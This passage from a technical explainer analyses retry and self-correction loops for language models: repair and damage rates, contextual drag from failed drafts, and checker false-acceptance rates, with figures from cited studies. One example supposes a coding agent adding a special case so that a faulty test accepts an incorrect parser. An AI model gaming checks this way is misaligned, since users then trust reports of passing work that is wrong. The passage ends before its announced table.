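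A second model can also add variety. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), it helps only if it does better than the first model on the tasks that the first still fails. Suppose one model has *p* = 0.5 on half the tasks and zero on the others, and a second model has the reverse pattern. Ten attempts by either model solve 50% of the tasks, while five attempts by each solve 97%. Real models overlap much more in which tasks they can solve. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual maths problems.

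### Failed attempts left in the context

When every retry starts from the same prompt, the floor is *p*. A loop that keeps its history gives the model a different context each time, with more failed work in it.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, measured what this does to 11 models on eight sets of reasoning problems. They selected problems that strong open models solved only some of the time, then compared accuracy from a clean prompt with accuracy when the prompt also contained one or two wrong solutions and told the model to check them first. On ten problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, one wrong solution cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, from 52% to 17.5%. GPT-5 fell only from 88.8% to 88.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.8%. On 13 problems from the 2025 competition, GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7% and Gemini 3 Pro from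 94.2% to 90.4%. With so few problems, drops of this size could be partly chance.

The wrong drafts also shaped the new answers. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, so solutions can be drawn as trees and compared. The models' new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong draft than were solutions written from a prompt without it. Telling the model that the draft was wrong did not restore its accuracy on most of the benchmarks. A perfect checker gives the model the same information, so its verdict alone may not prevent a wrong draft from making the next attempt less accurate.

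One cause may be that models copy text they have already seen. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) in a simulated office. Each model saw a record of a faulty tool call and the resulting error message. The average probability of choosing the faulty call from four candidates rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. Most of the rise remained when a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message, and Gumaan attributes 83% of the effect to the call's text being present.

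Replacing that text with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect, while an instruction not to repeat failed calls didn't reduce it. Within each model family, the larger model was less affected. Gumaan warns against extending the trend to much larger models, because the size at which the effect is projected to vanish ranges from 20 to 79 billion parameters, depending on which model the calculation leaves out.

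A fresh start removes the failed text, but something else must make the next attempt different. Gumaan found that models restarted from a clean context repeated failed calls 2.6 times as often as models that kept the usual transcript. The models always chose the most likely token, so the same context produced the same call. With random sampling, a fresh start gives the model another attempt with its original chance *p* of success.

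Starting fresh also discards the diagnosis, which can hurt the performance of a model that gains as much from feedback as StarCoder2 did on Thompson's password task. A compromise for the date parser is to start again without the faulty code, but add a sentence to the prompt saying that an earlier version read the month first.

The effect of a polluted context on convergence depends on whether the chance of success levels off above zero. Suppose the chance is 0.5 on the first attempt and 0.2 on every later one. After ten rounds, 6.7% of runs are unfinished, compared with 0.1% for fresh retries at 0.5. The loop is slower but still converges, because the chance never falls below 0.2. If each failure instead halves the chance, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125 and so on, 29% of runs never succeed. Cheng and colleagues found that accuracy fell further as wrong drafts accumulated. Qwen3-32B, for example,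 solved 78% of the selected Game of 24 problems from a clean prompt, 43% with one wrong draft and 25% with two. It is unclear from these figures where the decline would stop in a long run.

*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) proposes a levelling-off model, with one success probability for the first attempt and a lower one for all later attempts. The company Verdent reported that its coding agent solved 76.1% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If each attempt had an independent 76.1% chance of success on every task, three attempts would have solved 98.6%. Yang attributes the gap to failed attempts left in the context and calculates that the chance of success drops to 11.3% after the first failure.

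The model fits exactly because it has two adjustable numbers and only two figures to match. The figures fit just as well if context has no effect and the agent solves 81.2% of the tasks with probability 0.937 per attempt and never solves the rest. Yang also reports results for USEagent, which made five fresh, independent attempts. The same calculation predicts 86.7% for USEagent, but the actual figure was 49.5%. Failed attempts in the context cannot explain that gap, and Yang attributes it to differences in difficulty between tasks. The same explanation could apply to Verdent. Yang recommends always clearing the context before a retry, but that advice follows from the model's assumption that failures lower the chance of success, so the fit doesn't independently support it.

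### Why a benchmark average is not *p*

A benchmark score averages over many tasks, each with its own *p*. An average of 0.5 can mean that *p* is 0.5 on every task, or that *p* is 1 on half the tasks and 0 on the other half. After ten fresh attempts, 0.1% of the tasks remain unsolved in the first case and 50% in the second.

If the values of *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is again 0.5, and 9.1% of the tasks remain unsolved after ten attempts. The share unsolved after *n* attempts is 1/(*n* + 1), as in the second shrinking sequence above. Each task keeps the same *p* throughout, but the easy tasks are solved early, which leaves the hard ones. So a success rate that falls from round to round is not by itself evidence that the model is getting worse.

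Treating all tasks as equally hard never makes retries look worse than they are, and often makes them look much better. For two or more attempts, the chance that all of them fail, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is a curve that bends upwards, so its average over tasks can't be lower than its value at the average *p*. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 27% of attempts on a set of 128 maths problems. If the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The measured rates for individual problems give 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of them. Bjarnason and colleagues tested an agent on software bugs, and it solved 52.9% within five attempts. Its average score would imply 88% if the bugs were equally hard.

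Repeated failures on a single task help a user judge how hard it is. Suppose that *p* is 0.5 on half of a user's tasks and 0.01 on the other half. A new task has a 25.5% chance of being solved at the first attempt. After ten failures, it is almost certainly one of the hard ones, and the next attempt has about a 1.1% chance of success. The earlier result that past failures don't change the odds applies when *p* is known. Here, *p* for the task stays the same, but the user's estimate of it falls with each failure.

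### Repeated sampling up to 10,000 attempts

In 2024, Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. On competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. On maths problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000.

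The maths figures include any attempt whose final answer matches the known one, even if it was a lucky guess. This may help explain how Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% to 57%.

Over much of the range, coverage rose smoothly with the number of attempts, and Brown and colleagues fitted power laws to the logarithm of coverage. Later work explains such curves by how *p* varies across problems. Iyengar credits Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) with tracing the power law to many problems with very low success rates. Iyengar's general rule is that if the density of problems near *p* = 0 behaves like *p* to the power α − 1, the share still unsolved after *N* attempts eventually falls in proportion to *N* to the power −α.

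An even spread of *p* corresponds to α = 1, so ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many problems unsolved. At α = 0.5, the same improvement takes a hundred times as many attempts. The chance that any one problem with a positive *p* is still unsolved shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but progress across the whole benchmark is much slower because the remaining problems are increasingly the hardest ones.

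A model may never solve some problems, however many attempts it makes. Brown and colleagues also ran eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the competitive programming problems. None of the models solved any problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each, which the researchers tentatively attributed to a lack of code in the training data. If *p* had been as high as 1 in 1,000 on any problem, the chance of 10,000 failures on it would have been about 1 in 22,000.

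## When refinement can also break correct work

The damage probability *d* matters when a loop has no perfect checker. For example, a user may tell a model to review and improve its answer several times, with only the model's own opinion as a guide. Suppose the date-parsing agent receives this instruction when its function already meets the requirement. It might make the function more flexible by accepting 3/4/2025. That would break a correct function, because the day and month must each have two digits and this string should raise an error.

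### The share of correct work from round to round

Let *q* be the share of runs whose current work is correct. After one more revision, the correct runs are those that were already correct and stayed that way, plus those that the revision repaired:

```
new q = q(1 − d) + (1 − q)r
```

The share stops changing when breakages and repairs balance, which means *qd* = (1 − *q*)*r*. Solving for *q* gives the limit *r*/(*r* + *d*). Subtracting this limit from both sides of the update shows that each revision multiplies the distance from the limit by 1 − *r* − *d*. After *n* revisions:

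```
q = L + (1 − r − d)^n × (starting q − L),   where L = r/(r + d)
```

With *r* = 0.30 and *d* = 0.05, the limit is 0.30/0.35, or 85.7%, and each revision removes 35% of the remaining distance.

| Revisions | Correct, starting at 50% | Correct, starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 2 | 70.6% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 81.6% | 86.2% |
| 10 | 85.2% | 85.8% |

The same model with the same prompt improves the first group and makes the second group worse. One revision raises the share correct only if *r* is greater than *d* × *q*/(1 − *q*). Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that this requirement rises steeply as *q* increases. At 75% correct, *r* has to exceed three times *d*, and at 95% it has to exceed 19 times *d*. Since *r* can't be more than 1, a revision at 95% correct can't raise the share if *d* is above 5.3%. Liu and Meng use the same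 comparison in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* to decide when to stop revising.

The share of runs that are correct levels off, but individual runs keep switching between correct and incorrect indefinitely. A correct draft has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of staying correct through 20 more revisions. About 86% of such drafts are correct after the twentieth revision, because later revisions have repaired most of the ones that broke. On average, a run stays correct for 20 revisions at a time and incorrect for 3.3. A user who stops at an arbitrary late round has a one-in-seven chance of getting incorrect work, and running more rounds won't reduce that chance.

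### Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning

*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* builds a method on this two-state chain. The model solves a problem, then goes through a fixed number of rounds with two calls each. In the first call, it writes a short report on its current solution and judges the solution correct or incorrect. In the second, it receives the solution and the report and has to provide "a corrected solution", even if the report judged the solution correct. Because the number of rounds is fixed, a mistaken verdict can't end the loop early.

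The paper claims that convergence to a correct solution is guaranteed as long as *r* is even slightly greater than *d*, but this condition only means that a run's long-term probability of being correct, *r*/(*r* + *d*), is above one half. With *r* = 0.06 and *d* = 0.05, the limit is 54.5%, so a single run is wrong in about 45% of late rounds. A reliable answer requires a majority vote over many parallel runs. At that limit, more than half of 64 independent runs are correct about 73% of the time, and more than half of 1,000 runs are correct 99.8% of the time. If every run starts with an incorrect solution, the vote also has to wait 22 revisions for the expected share of correct runs to pass 50%.

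The experiment used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. A vote over 128 fresh attempts had failed on nine of them. The researchers ran the loop 64 times on each of the nine and took a vote over the last ten answers from every run, which was correct on five. Across all 60 problems, average accuracy rose from 82.8% to 89.3% on the 2024 competition and from 74.4% to 83.4% on the 2025 one.

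A problem counts as "unsolved" here if the vote failed, even if some attempts were correct. Some fresh attempts were correct on seven of the nine problems, and on one of those, 18% were. With a perfect checker, fresh retries would have solved that problem in five or six attempts on average.

The strongest case is a geometry problem about a pentagon, which no fresh attempt solved. After 80 rounds, a quarter of the late answers were correct and the vote picked the right one. The paper gives the token use as about 10 million, which is roughly the maximum for one run of 80 rounds, with two calls per round and a limit of 64,000 tokens per call. All 64 runs could therefore have used up to 640 million. They made about 10,000 model calls, compared with 128 for the fresh attempts, so the result doesn't show that the model could never have solved the problem directly.

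In the reasoning the paper prints for this problem, one report rejected a wrong answer based on a claimed sum of distances of 70.07 at another point, which is below the true minimum of about 70.91. The next revision gave the correct final number but included the claim that the pentagon's shape made the minimum impossible to reach. Solutions in this experiment count as correct if their final number matches the known answer, even if the argument is unsound.

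On three of the five solved problems, only 40%, 20% and 25% of late answers were correct. If those runs had settled, *d* was greater than *r* on all three (four times as great where the share was 20%). As the paper acknowledges, the votes still succeeded because the incorrect answers were scattered over many numbers, so the correct answer was the most common one without having a majority. Voting therefore didn't need *r* > *d* in these cases, but it did depend on how the errors were distributed. If 25% of runs give the right answer and 30% share one wrong answer, the vote will probably be wrong, and adding runs makes that more likely.

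Voting is also harder for programs than for whole numbers, since two correct date parsers rarely have the same text. An agent could group functions by their outputs on a large set of dates and choose the largest group. But many runs might make the obvious mistake of reading the month first, and their functions would all be in the same group, which could be the largest.

For comparison, the same model also ran in a pipeline by Yichen Huang and Lin Yang that had worked well with stronger models. The pipeline accepts a solution once it passes the model's own verification five times in a row, and gives up after ten failures in a row. With this pipeline, the model solved two of the nine problems. Some runs gave up too soon, and others accepted wrong answers.

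### Whether the probabilities stay constant

The paper never measures *r* or *d*. It assumes that both are constant for a given problem, on the grounds that each round receives only the current solution and not the earlier ones. This does remove one cause of change, the accumulated failed drafts that Cheng and colleagues found to be harmful, but those drafts still accumulate in a coding agent that keeps its full history.

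Even without any history, a single Incorrect state can be too coarse. A wrong date parser may have a slip in its error handling, or it may be based on the assumption that the requirement meant American dates. Most revisions fix the slip but leave the assumption in place. The cases left after ten rounds are the ones that are hard to repair, just as hard tasks are the ones left under fresh retries, so the measured repair probability falls.

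Differences between tasks have the same effect. Suppose *r* is 0.55 on half of a user's tasks and 0.05 on the other half, *d* is 0.05 on all of them, and half of the work on each kind starts out correct. Measured over the first revision, *r* is 0.30 and *d* is 0.05, the same values as before. The two-state model correctly predicts 62.5% after that revision, but then it goes wrong:

| Revisions | Predicted from the pooled *r* and *d* | Actual share correct |
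|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 70.6% | 67.5% |
| 5 | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| Limit | 85.7% | 70.8% |

The easier tasks approach 91.7%, while the harder ones stay at 50%. By the second revision, the measured *r* has dropped from 0.30 to 0.22. If tasks differ in *r* but not in *d*, and all start with the same share correct, pooling them always overestimates the limit.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) gives some evidence that the first revision differs from later ones. In runs of up to five passes, the information gained from each additional pass fell to nearly zero after the first revision. If *r* and *d* were constant, each round's accuracy gain would be 1 − *r* − *d* times the previous round's, so with the values above, the second revision would still bring 65% of the first one's gain. The comparison is rough because information gain and accuracy are different measures, but such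 a sudden drop is hard to reconcile with small, constant values of *r* and *d*.

### A curve predicted from one revision

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the constant-rate model on real systems in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They measured the Confidence Level, which is the chance that a correct answer stays correct after a revision (1 − *d*), and the Critique Score, which is the chance that an incorrect answer becomes correct (*r*). They used these and the initial accuracy to predict accuracy after each revision with the formula derived above. They call the limit of the predicted accuracy the upper bound.

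Yang and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Qwen-Max and Llama3-8B-Instruct, on eight sets of tasks such as school mathematics, short programs and yes/no questions, though they did not test every model on every set. Each revision prompt contained the question and the model's previous answer, then asked the question again. The researchers estimated the two quantities from a single revision and compared the predicted curve with the average accuracy over five rounds. The plotted curves lie close together, but the paper gives no numerical measure of the fit. Its evidence that the two quantities stay nearly constant from round to round comes from only one model, Llama3-8B-Instruct.

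In a more direct test of the theory, the researchers chose the initial answers so that the starting accuracy was 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, accuracy approached the same final value from every start, as the two-state model predicts. Accuracy fell towards that value in the runs that started at 100%, so "upper bound" is a misleading name for a limit that can be approached from either side. The paper also reports that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same model abandoned correct answers when the prompt included "Are you sure?", and its accuracy fell towards a limit below its starting point.

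Yang and colleagues' formula for estimating a question's repair probability, *r*, is wrong as printed for multiple-choice questions. It adds up, over all the wrong options, the chance of choosing that option first and then switching to the right one. This sum is the chance of being wrong and then recovering, but *r* is that chance divided by the chance that the first answer is wrong. If the first answer is correct 80% of the time and the model corrects half of its wrong answers, *r* is 0.5, but the printed formula gives 0.1. Their formula for free-form answers includes the division.

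Yang and colleagues conclude that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", meaning revision without any outside feedback, because accuracy can't pass the limit. Whether that follows depends on how high the limit is. At *r* = 0.30, reducing *d* from 0.05 to 0.005 raises it from 85.7% to 98.4%. They also tested only models that answer without reasoning at length first.

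### Self-correction without outside feedback since 2023

The doubts about intrinsic self-correction go back to 2023, when Jie Huang and colleagues reported that models could not use it to improve their reasoning. On a sample of 200 GSM8K problems, GPT-4 had 191 correct answers at first and 183 after one round of revision. Reitich shows that these totals reveal little about *r*. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so the revision repaired between 0 and 9 of them and broke between 8 and 17 correct ones. *d* is therefore between 4% and 9%, while *r* could be anything from 0 to 1. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers used the known answers to revise only the wrong ones, and the total rose to 195. Since that version couldn't break correct answers, it must have repaired exactly four.

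The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no earlier work showing successful self-correction on general tasks when the only feedback came from the prompted model itself. Self-correction did work when the model had reliable outside feedback or large-scale training for it, and on some tasks unusually suited to it.

Later evidence is more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models, including several reasoning models, on three sets of tasks. A single round of revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. Losses were most common on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short texts, where accuracy fell for 20 of 28 models, compared with 10 of 28 on GSM8K.

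*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result with five models, including versions of Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. Revision raised the models' average score on every benchmark. The largest gains came on satisfiability problems, where the model has to find true/false values that make a logical formula true. On these problems, revision removed about two thirds of the errors, and no more than 2.1% of any model's answers went from correct to incorrect. Solutions to such problems are hard to find but easy to check, which may explain why revision rarely broke correct answers.

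The next table gives *r* and *d*, calculated from results published by Zhang and by Stav and colleagues. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of expert-level questions. The last column shows where accuracy would end up if *r* and *d* stayed constant, an assumption neither study tested.

| Model and task | Correct at first | *r* | *d* | After one revision | Limit |
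|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35% | 19% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48% | 4.2% | 86.1% | 92% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 27% | 2.5% | 92.2% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 25% | 3.5% | 85.1% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE multiple choice | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | 35.4% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% | 34% |

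The reasoning models in the table break only a few percent of their correct answers on tasks they do well, but they also start with few errors to repair, so the net gain is small or negative. Phi-4-reasoning-plus already starts above its limit. Its figures may be unreliable, because Zhang capped its reasoning at 1,024 tokens and about half of the initial traces hit the cap.

On HLE, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than a quarter of its correct answers in one revision. When a model is mostly guessing, revision often replaces one guess with another. The changes for the two Gemini models and Claude Haiku 4.5 in the table were not statistically significant.

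Reasoning models also revise while working out their first answer, often with a sentence that begins "Wait". *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) examined how reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers, changes this habit. The researchers inserted errors into partly finished reasoning. After training, "Wait" followed 73.7% of the passages with an error, up from 47.1%, but also 25.4% of the passages without one, up from 19.9%. The additional false alarms give the model more chances to damage correct work.

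Detecting an error is different from correcting it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a Claude model detected 10% of its errors but corrected 29%, while GPT-3.5 detected 82% and corrected 27%. The paper suggests that some models correct errors by solving the problem again, without recognizing that the first answer was wrong. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, the researchers told five models whether their first answers were right. All five were more accurate than with unaided reflection, by between 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 7.4 points for GPT-4o. Much of the gain may come from the models leaving correct answers unchanged.

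*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that most models judged their own answers correctly 60–80% of the time. When those judgements were used to choose which answers to revise, repeated rounds of revision mostly broke more answers than they fixed.

The 2023 finding was therefore too broad as a general rule. Current models can improve their work without outside feedback, most dependably when they can check an answer against explicit conditions. It is hard to predict from the model alone whether it will do so on a particular task. Most of the newer measurements cover only one revision, and *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, which covers many more, tested a single small model.

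### Estimating *r* and *d* from before-and-after pairs

To estimate the two probabilities, a user needs a set of drafts, one revision of each, and a reliable label for every version. Reitich requires that the same rule decide correctness before and after the revision, and that the model, prompt and other inputs stay the same throughout. A checker's "accept" cannot replace the label for either the draft or the revision.

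The labels sort the pairs into four groups: incorrect work that became correct, incorrect work that stayed incorrect, correct work that became incorrect, and correct work that stayed correct. Then:

```
r = (incorrect → correct) / (all initially incorrect)
d = (correct → incorrect) / (all initially correct)
```

For small samples, Reitich adds 0.5 to each numerator and 1 to each denominator so that an estimate isn't exactly 0 or 1 just because there were few cases.

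Suppose the date-parsing agent writes 200 functions, 100 of which pass a thorough test over many dates and malformed strings. It then revises each function once. If 30 of the incorrect functions become correct and 5 of the correct ones break, the estimates are *r* = 0.30 and *d* = 0.05. The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.22 to 0.40 for *r* and 0.02 to 0.11 for *d*. Combining the ends of these intervals gives a limit between 66% (least favourable) and 95% (most favourable). Two hundred labelled pairs are therefore too few to tell whether accuracy will rise or fall in a loop that starts at 90%.

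Most of the uncertainty comes from *d*, because damage is rare. Measuring a *d* of about 5% to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,800 initially correct drafts. Even if refinement damages none of 100 correct drafts, *d* could still be 3%, which at *r* = 0.30 would mean a limit of 91% instead of 100%.

Each estimate applies only to the set-up that produced it. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and 28 of them then failed. When the prompt also included material written by another model, 100 failed, so *d* rose from 8% to 28% with the same programs and the same instruction. Zhang compared five revision prompts on BoolQ with 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral prompt lowered it least. Prompts that pushed the model harder to change its answer broke more answers than they fixed.

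Predictions can also become less accurate when the mix of tasks changes. In Reitich's arithmetic experiments, pooled estimates predicted accuracy to within about 0.8 percentage points on new problems with the same mix of difficulty levels. When the new problems were all of one level, the average error was 7.1 points. Using separate estimates for each level reduced it to 3.8 points.

Before extrapolating to many rounds, the user should revise the same drafts again and label the results. The second revision gives a new estimate of *r* from the drafts that were incorrect after the first revision, and a new estimate of *d* from those that were correct. In the mixed set of tasks above, *r* would fall from 0.30 to 0.22, showing that the single-revision forecast of 85.7% was too high. This also requires a large enough sample, because with 100 incorrect drafts a drop of that size could be due to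 chance.

The labels need checking if another model supplies them. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, human experts labelled 60 sentences from reasoning traces, and the share they counted as revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% over training. When one of the two model judges labelled the same sentences, the share fell from 26.0% to 12.9%.

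## When the checker errs or tests less than the requirement

A checker's false acceptance rate *f* is the chance that it accepts incorrect work, and its false rejection rate *g* is the chance that it rejects correct work. If *f* is above zero, a loop can accept and return incorrect work. How often that happens depends on both the checker and how often the model produces correct work.

### Fresh retries

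A round of fresh retries has three possible outcomes. With probability *p*(1 − *g*), the model produces correct work and the checker accepts it. With probability (1 − *p*)*f*, the model produces incorrect work and the checker accepts that. Otherwise the checker rejects the attempt, and the loop discards it and starts again from the same position. The rejected rounds leave no trace, so the share of accepted work that is correct is:

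```
share correct = p(1 − g) / [p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f]
```

The table shows the results for a checker that makes each kind of mistake 5% of the time.

| *p* | Chance of acceptance per round | Share of accepted work that is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 68% |
| 0.01 | 5.9% | 16% |
| 0.001 | 5.1% | 1.9% |

The number of rounds doesn't appear in the formula, so allowing more rounds cannot raise these shares. It only lets more runs end in acceptance. At *p* = 0.01, 46% of runs have been accepted after ten rounds and 95% after fifty. Between ten and fifty rounds, the share of all runs that return correct work rises from 7% to 15%, while the share that return incorrect work marked "accepted" rises from 38% to 80%. With a limit of ten rounds, many of those incorrect runs would have ended as "not accepted", and the user would have known that the task was unfinished.

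The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. An acceptance multiplies the odds that the work is correct by (1 − *g*)/*f*, which is 19 for this checker. At *p* = 0.01, the odds rise from 1:99 to 19:99. Checkers with the same discrimination *J* = 1 − *f* − *g* can have different multipliers, except at *J* = 0, where the multiplier is always 1 and an acceptance carries no information. For example, a checker with *f* = 0.10 and *g* = 0 and one with *f* = 0.01 and *g* = 0.09 both have *J* = 0.90, but their multipliers are 10 and 91. At *p* = 0.01, 9% of the work the first checker accepts is correct, compared with 48% for the second.

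False acceptances are the more serious problem on hard tasks because they end the loop, whereas false rejections only add rounds. If 1% of attempts are correct (*p* = 0.01) and the checker rejects 5% of those (*g* = 0.05), it can accept no more than about 1 in 2,000 incorrect attempts (*f*) for 95% of accepted work to be correct.

A small *f* does little harm over a few rounds. Iyengar proves that false acceptances reduce the chance of returning correct work within *N* attempts by at most *N* × *f*, compared with a checker that has the same *g* but never accepts incorrect work. With *f* = 0.001 and ten attempts, the loss is at most one percentage point.

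### Measurements of the limit

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this limit on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Each problem has a few original tests and a much larger extended set. They used the original tests as the checker and counted a program as correct only if it also passed the extended tests. They collected at least 200 attempts per problem from each model on HumanEval and at least 50 on MBPP.

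One of the problems is to return the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a function that also converted every number to an integer. The function passed the original tests, which contained only integers, and failed the extended ones, which included decimals.

Accepted programs were more often incorrect when they came from weaker models. For many of the models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so even unlimited retries could not bring them up to that rate.

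The researchers also calculated the best limit on attempts when accepting a correct program scores one point, accepting an incorrect one loses a set number of points, and accepting none scores zero. With a four-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown, even though the calculation did not deduct points for computing. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was to make no attempt.

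On a single task with a constant *p*, there would be no reason to stop after five attempts, since an acceptance in round 50 is as likely to be correct as one in round 1. The limit comes from the mix of tasks. Stroebl and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval with a simple model in which 58% of tasks are easy (*p* = 0.87), 42% are hard (*p* = 0.13), *f* is 0.25 and *g* is 0. Accepted work is then correct 96% of the time on easy tasks and 37% of the time on hard ones. After two rejections, 97% of the remaining tasks are hard. If an incorrect program costs as much as a correct one earns, a third attempt loses points on average, so the best limit is two. (The printed formula for the expected reward uses the updated share of hard tasks where it needs the original one. This distorts the size of the reward but not the best limit.)

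The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the specific numbers will not carry over to current models. The best limit also varied between models for reasons the researchers could not identify. The share of accepted programs that were incorrect rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for Code Llama. The researchers excluded problems on which a program passed the extended tests but failed the original ones, so the measurements don't include false rejections.

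Iyengar's October 2026 paper extends the same formula to tasks with different values of *p* and *f*, to several models working together and to repeated checks. It also reports that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the incorrect programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. Iyengar calls this a replication, but it measures something different from the 2024 finding, which it only appears to contradict. The 31% is a share of GPT-4o's incorrect programs, whereas Stroebl and colleagues plotted the share of accepted programs that were correct.

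Both results can hold because a stronger model can make far fewer mistakes, even if the tests miss a larger share of them. Suppose a weak model has *p* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.015, while a strong one has *p* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.31. If *g* is zero, 88% of the weak model's accepted work is correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's.

The false acceptance rate therefore depends on the model as well as the tests, so users need to measure it again when they change the model. It also varies between tasks. Iyengar found that the public tests for a set of competition programming problems accepted no incorrect programs on most problems but accepted many on a few.

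False rejections matter more when the loop has few attempts. In one experiment, a model judged each bug fix that a software agent proposed. When the agent had only one attempt per bug, discarding the rejected fixes lowered the share of bugs solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the rejected fixes were correct.

### Revisions

A revision starts from the rejected work, so the outcome depends on the repair probability *r* and the damage probability *d*. Let *A* be the chance that a run ends with correct work if the work about to be checked is correct, and *B* the chance if it is incorrect.

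```
A = (1 − g) + g[(1 − d)A + dB]
B = (1 − f)[rA + (1 − r)B]
```

In the first equation, the checker accepts the correct work with probability 1 − *g*, and the run ends well. Otherwise the model revises work that needed no revision, and it either leaves the work correct or breaks it. In the second equation, the checker accepts the incorrect work with probability *f*. The run then ends badly, so this outcome adds nothing to *B*. With probability 1 − *f* the checker rejects the work, and the revision may repair it. Solving the two equations gives:

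```
B = (1 − f)(1 − g)r / [(1 − f)(1 − g)r + f(1 − g + gd)]
A = (1 − g + gdB) / (1 − g + gd)
```

With *f* = 0.05, *g* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.3, a run that starts with incorrect work ends with correct work 79% of the time if *r* = 0.2, but only 27% of the time if *r* = 0.02. Given unlimited rounds, both loops are certain to end in acceptance, because the checker has at least a 5% chance of accepting the current work in every round. Both would therefore appear to always succeed if judged only by acceptance.

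The outcome depends mainly on whether the agent repairs the work before the checker wrongly accepts it. The next table gives the chance that a run starting with incorrect work ends with correct work, still with *g* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.3.

| *f* | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 44% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 79% | 27% |
| 0.01 | 95% | 66% |
| 0.001 | 99.5% | 95% |

*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* gives an equivalent formula for a loop with repeated checks. It proves that if a false acceptance is at least as likely as a repair, a run that starts with incorrect work ends with correct work at most half the time.

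Damage has little effect in these examples. A revision breaks correct work 30% of the time, but the loop revises correct work only after a false rejection, which is rare at *g* = 0.1. Reducing *d* to zero would therefore raise the 79% by less than one point. For the same reason, a run that starts with correct work ends with it correct 99% of the time at *r* = 0.2 and 98% at *r* = 0.02.

With *p* = 0.1 and the same *f*, *g* and *d*, 67% of accepted work is correct under fresh retries. If the loop makes one attempt and then revises it, 81% is correct at *r* = 0.2 and 34% at *r* = 0.02. The two methods give the same result when *r* is about 0.09, close to *p*. When the repair rate is low, the loop keeps submitting the same kind of incorrect work, and each check is another chance for the checker to accept it.

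All this assumes that the checker's errors are independent from one round to the next, which is not true of a fixed test suite. If the Christmas Day test has a typo in its expected date, the suite rejects every correct parser, so *g* is 1 and the formulas give zero for both *A* and *B*. The loop can still accept an incorrect parser if the model adds a special case that returns the mistyped date for Christmas.

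### Repeated checks

If a checker's errors are independent from one run to the next, a loop can reduce false acceptances by requiring several passes in a row. A checker with *f* = 0.3 accepts incorrect work five times in a row with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. But correct work must also pass all five times, so with *g* = 0.1 the false rejection rate rises from 10% to 41%.

If the checker makes the same mistake every time, five passes provide no more information than one. Real checkers may fall in between. Suppose 20% of a model's incorrect answers are so plausible that the checker accepts them 90% of the time, and it accepts the other 80% only 15% of the time. The checker still accepts 30% of incorrect answers on average, but nearly 12% of them now pass five checks. The table shows the effect on fresh retries with *p* = 0.1.

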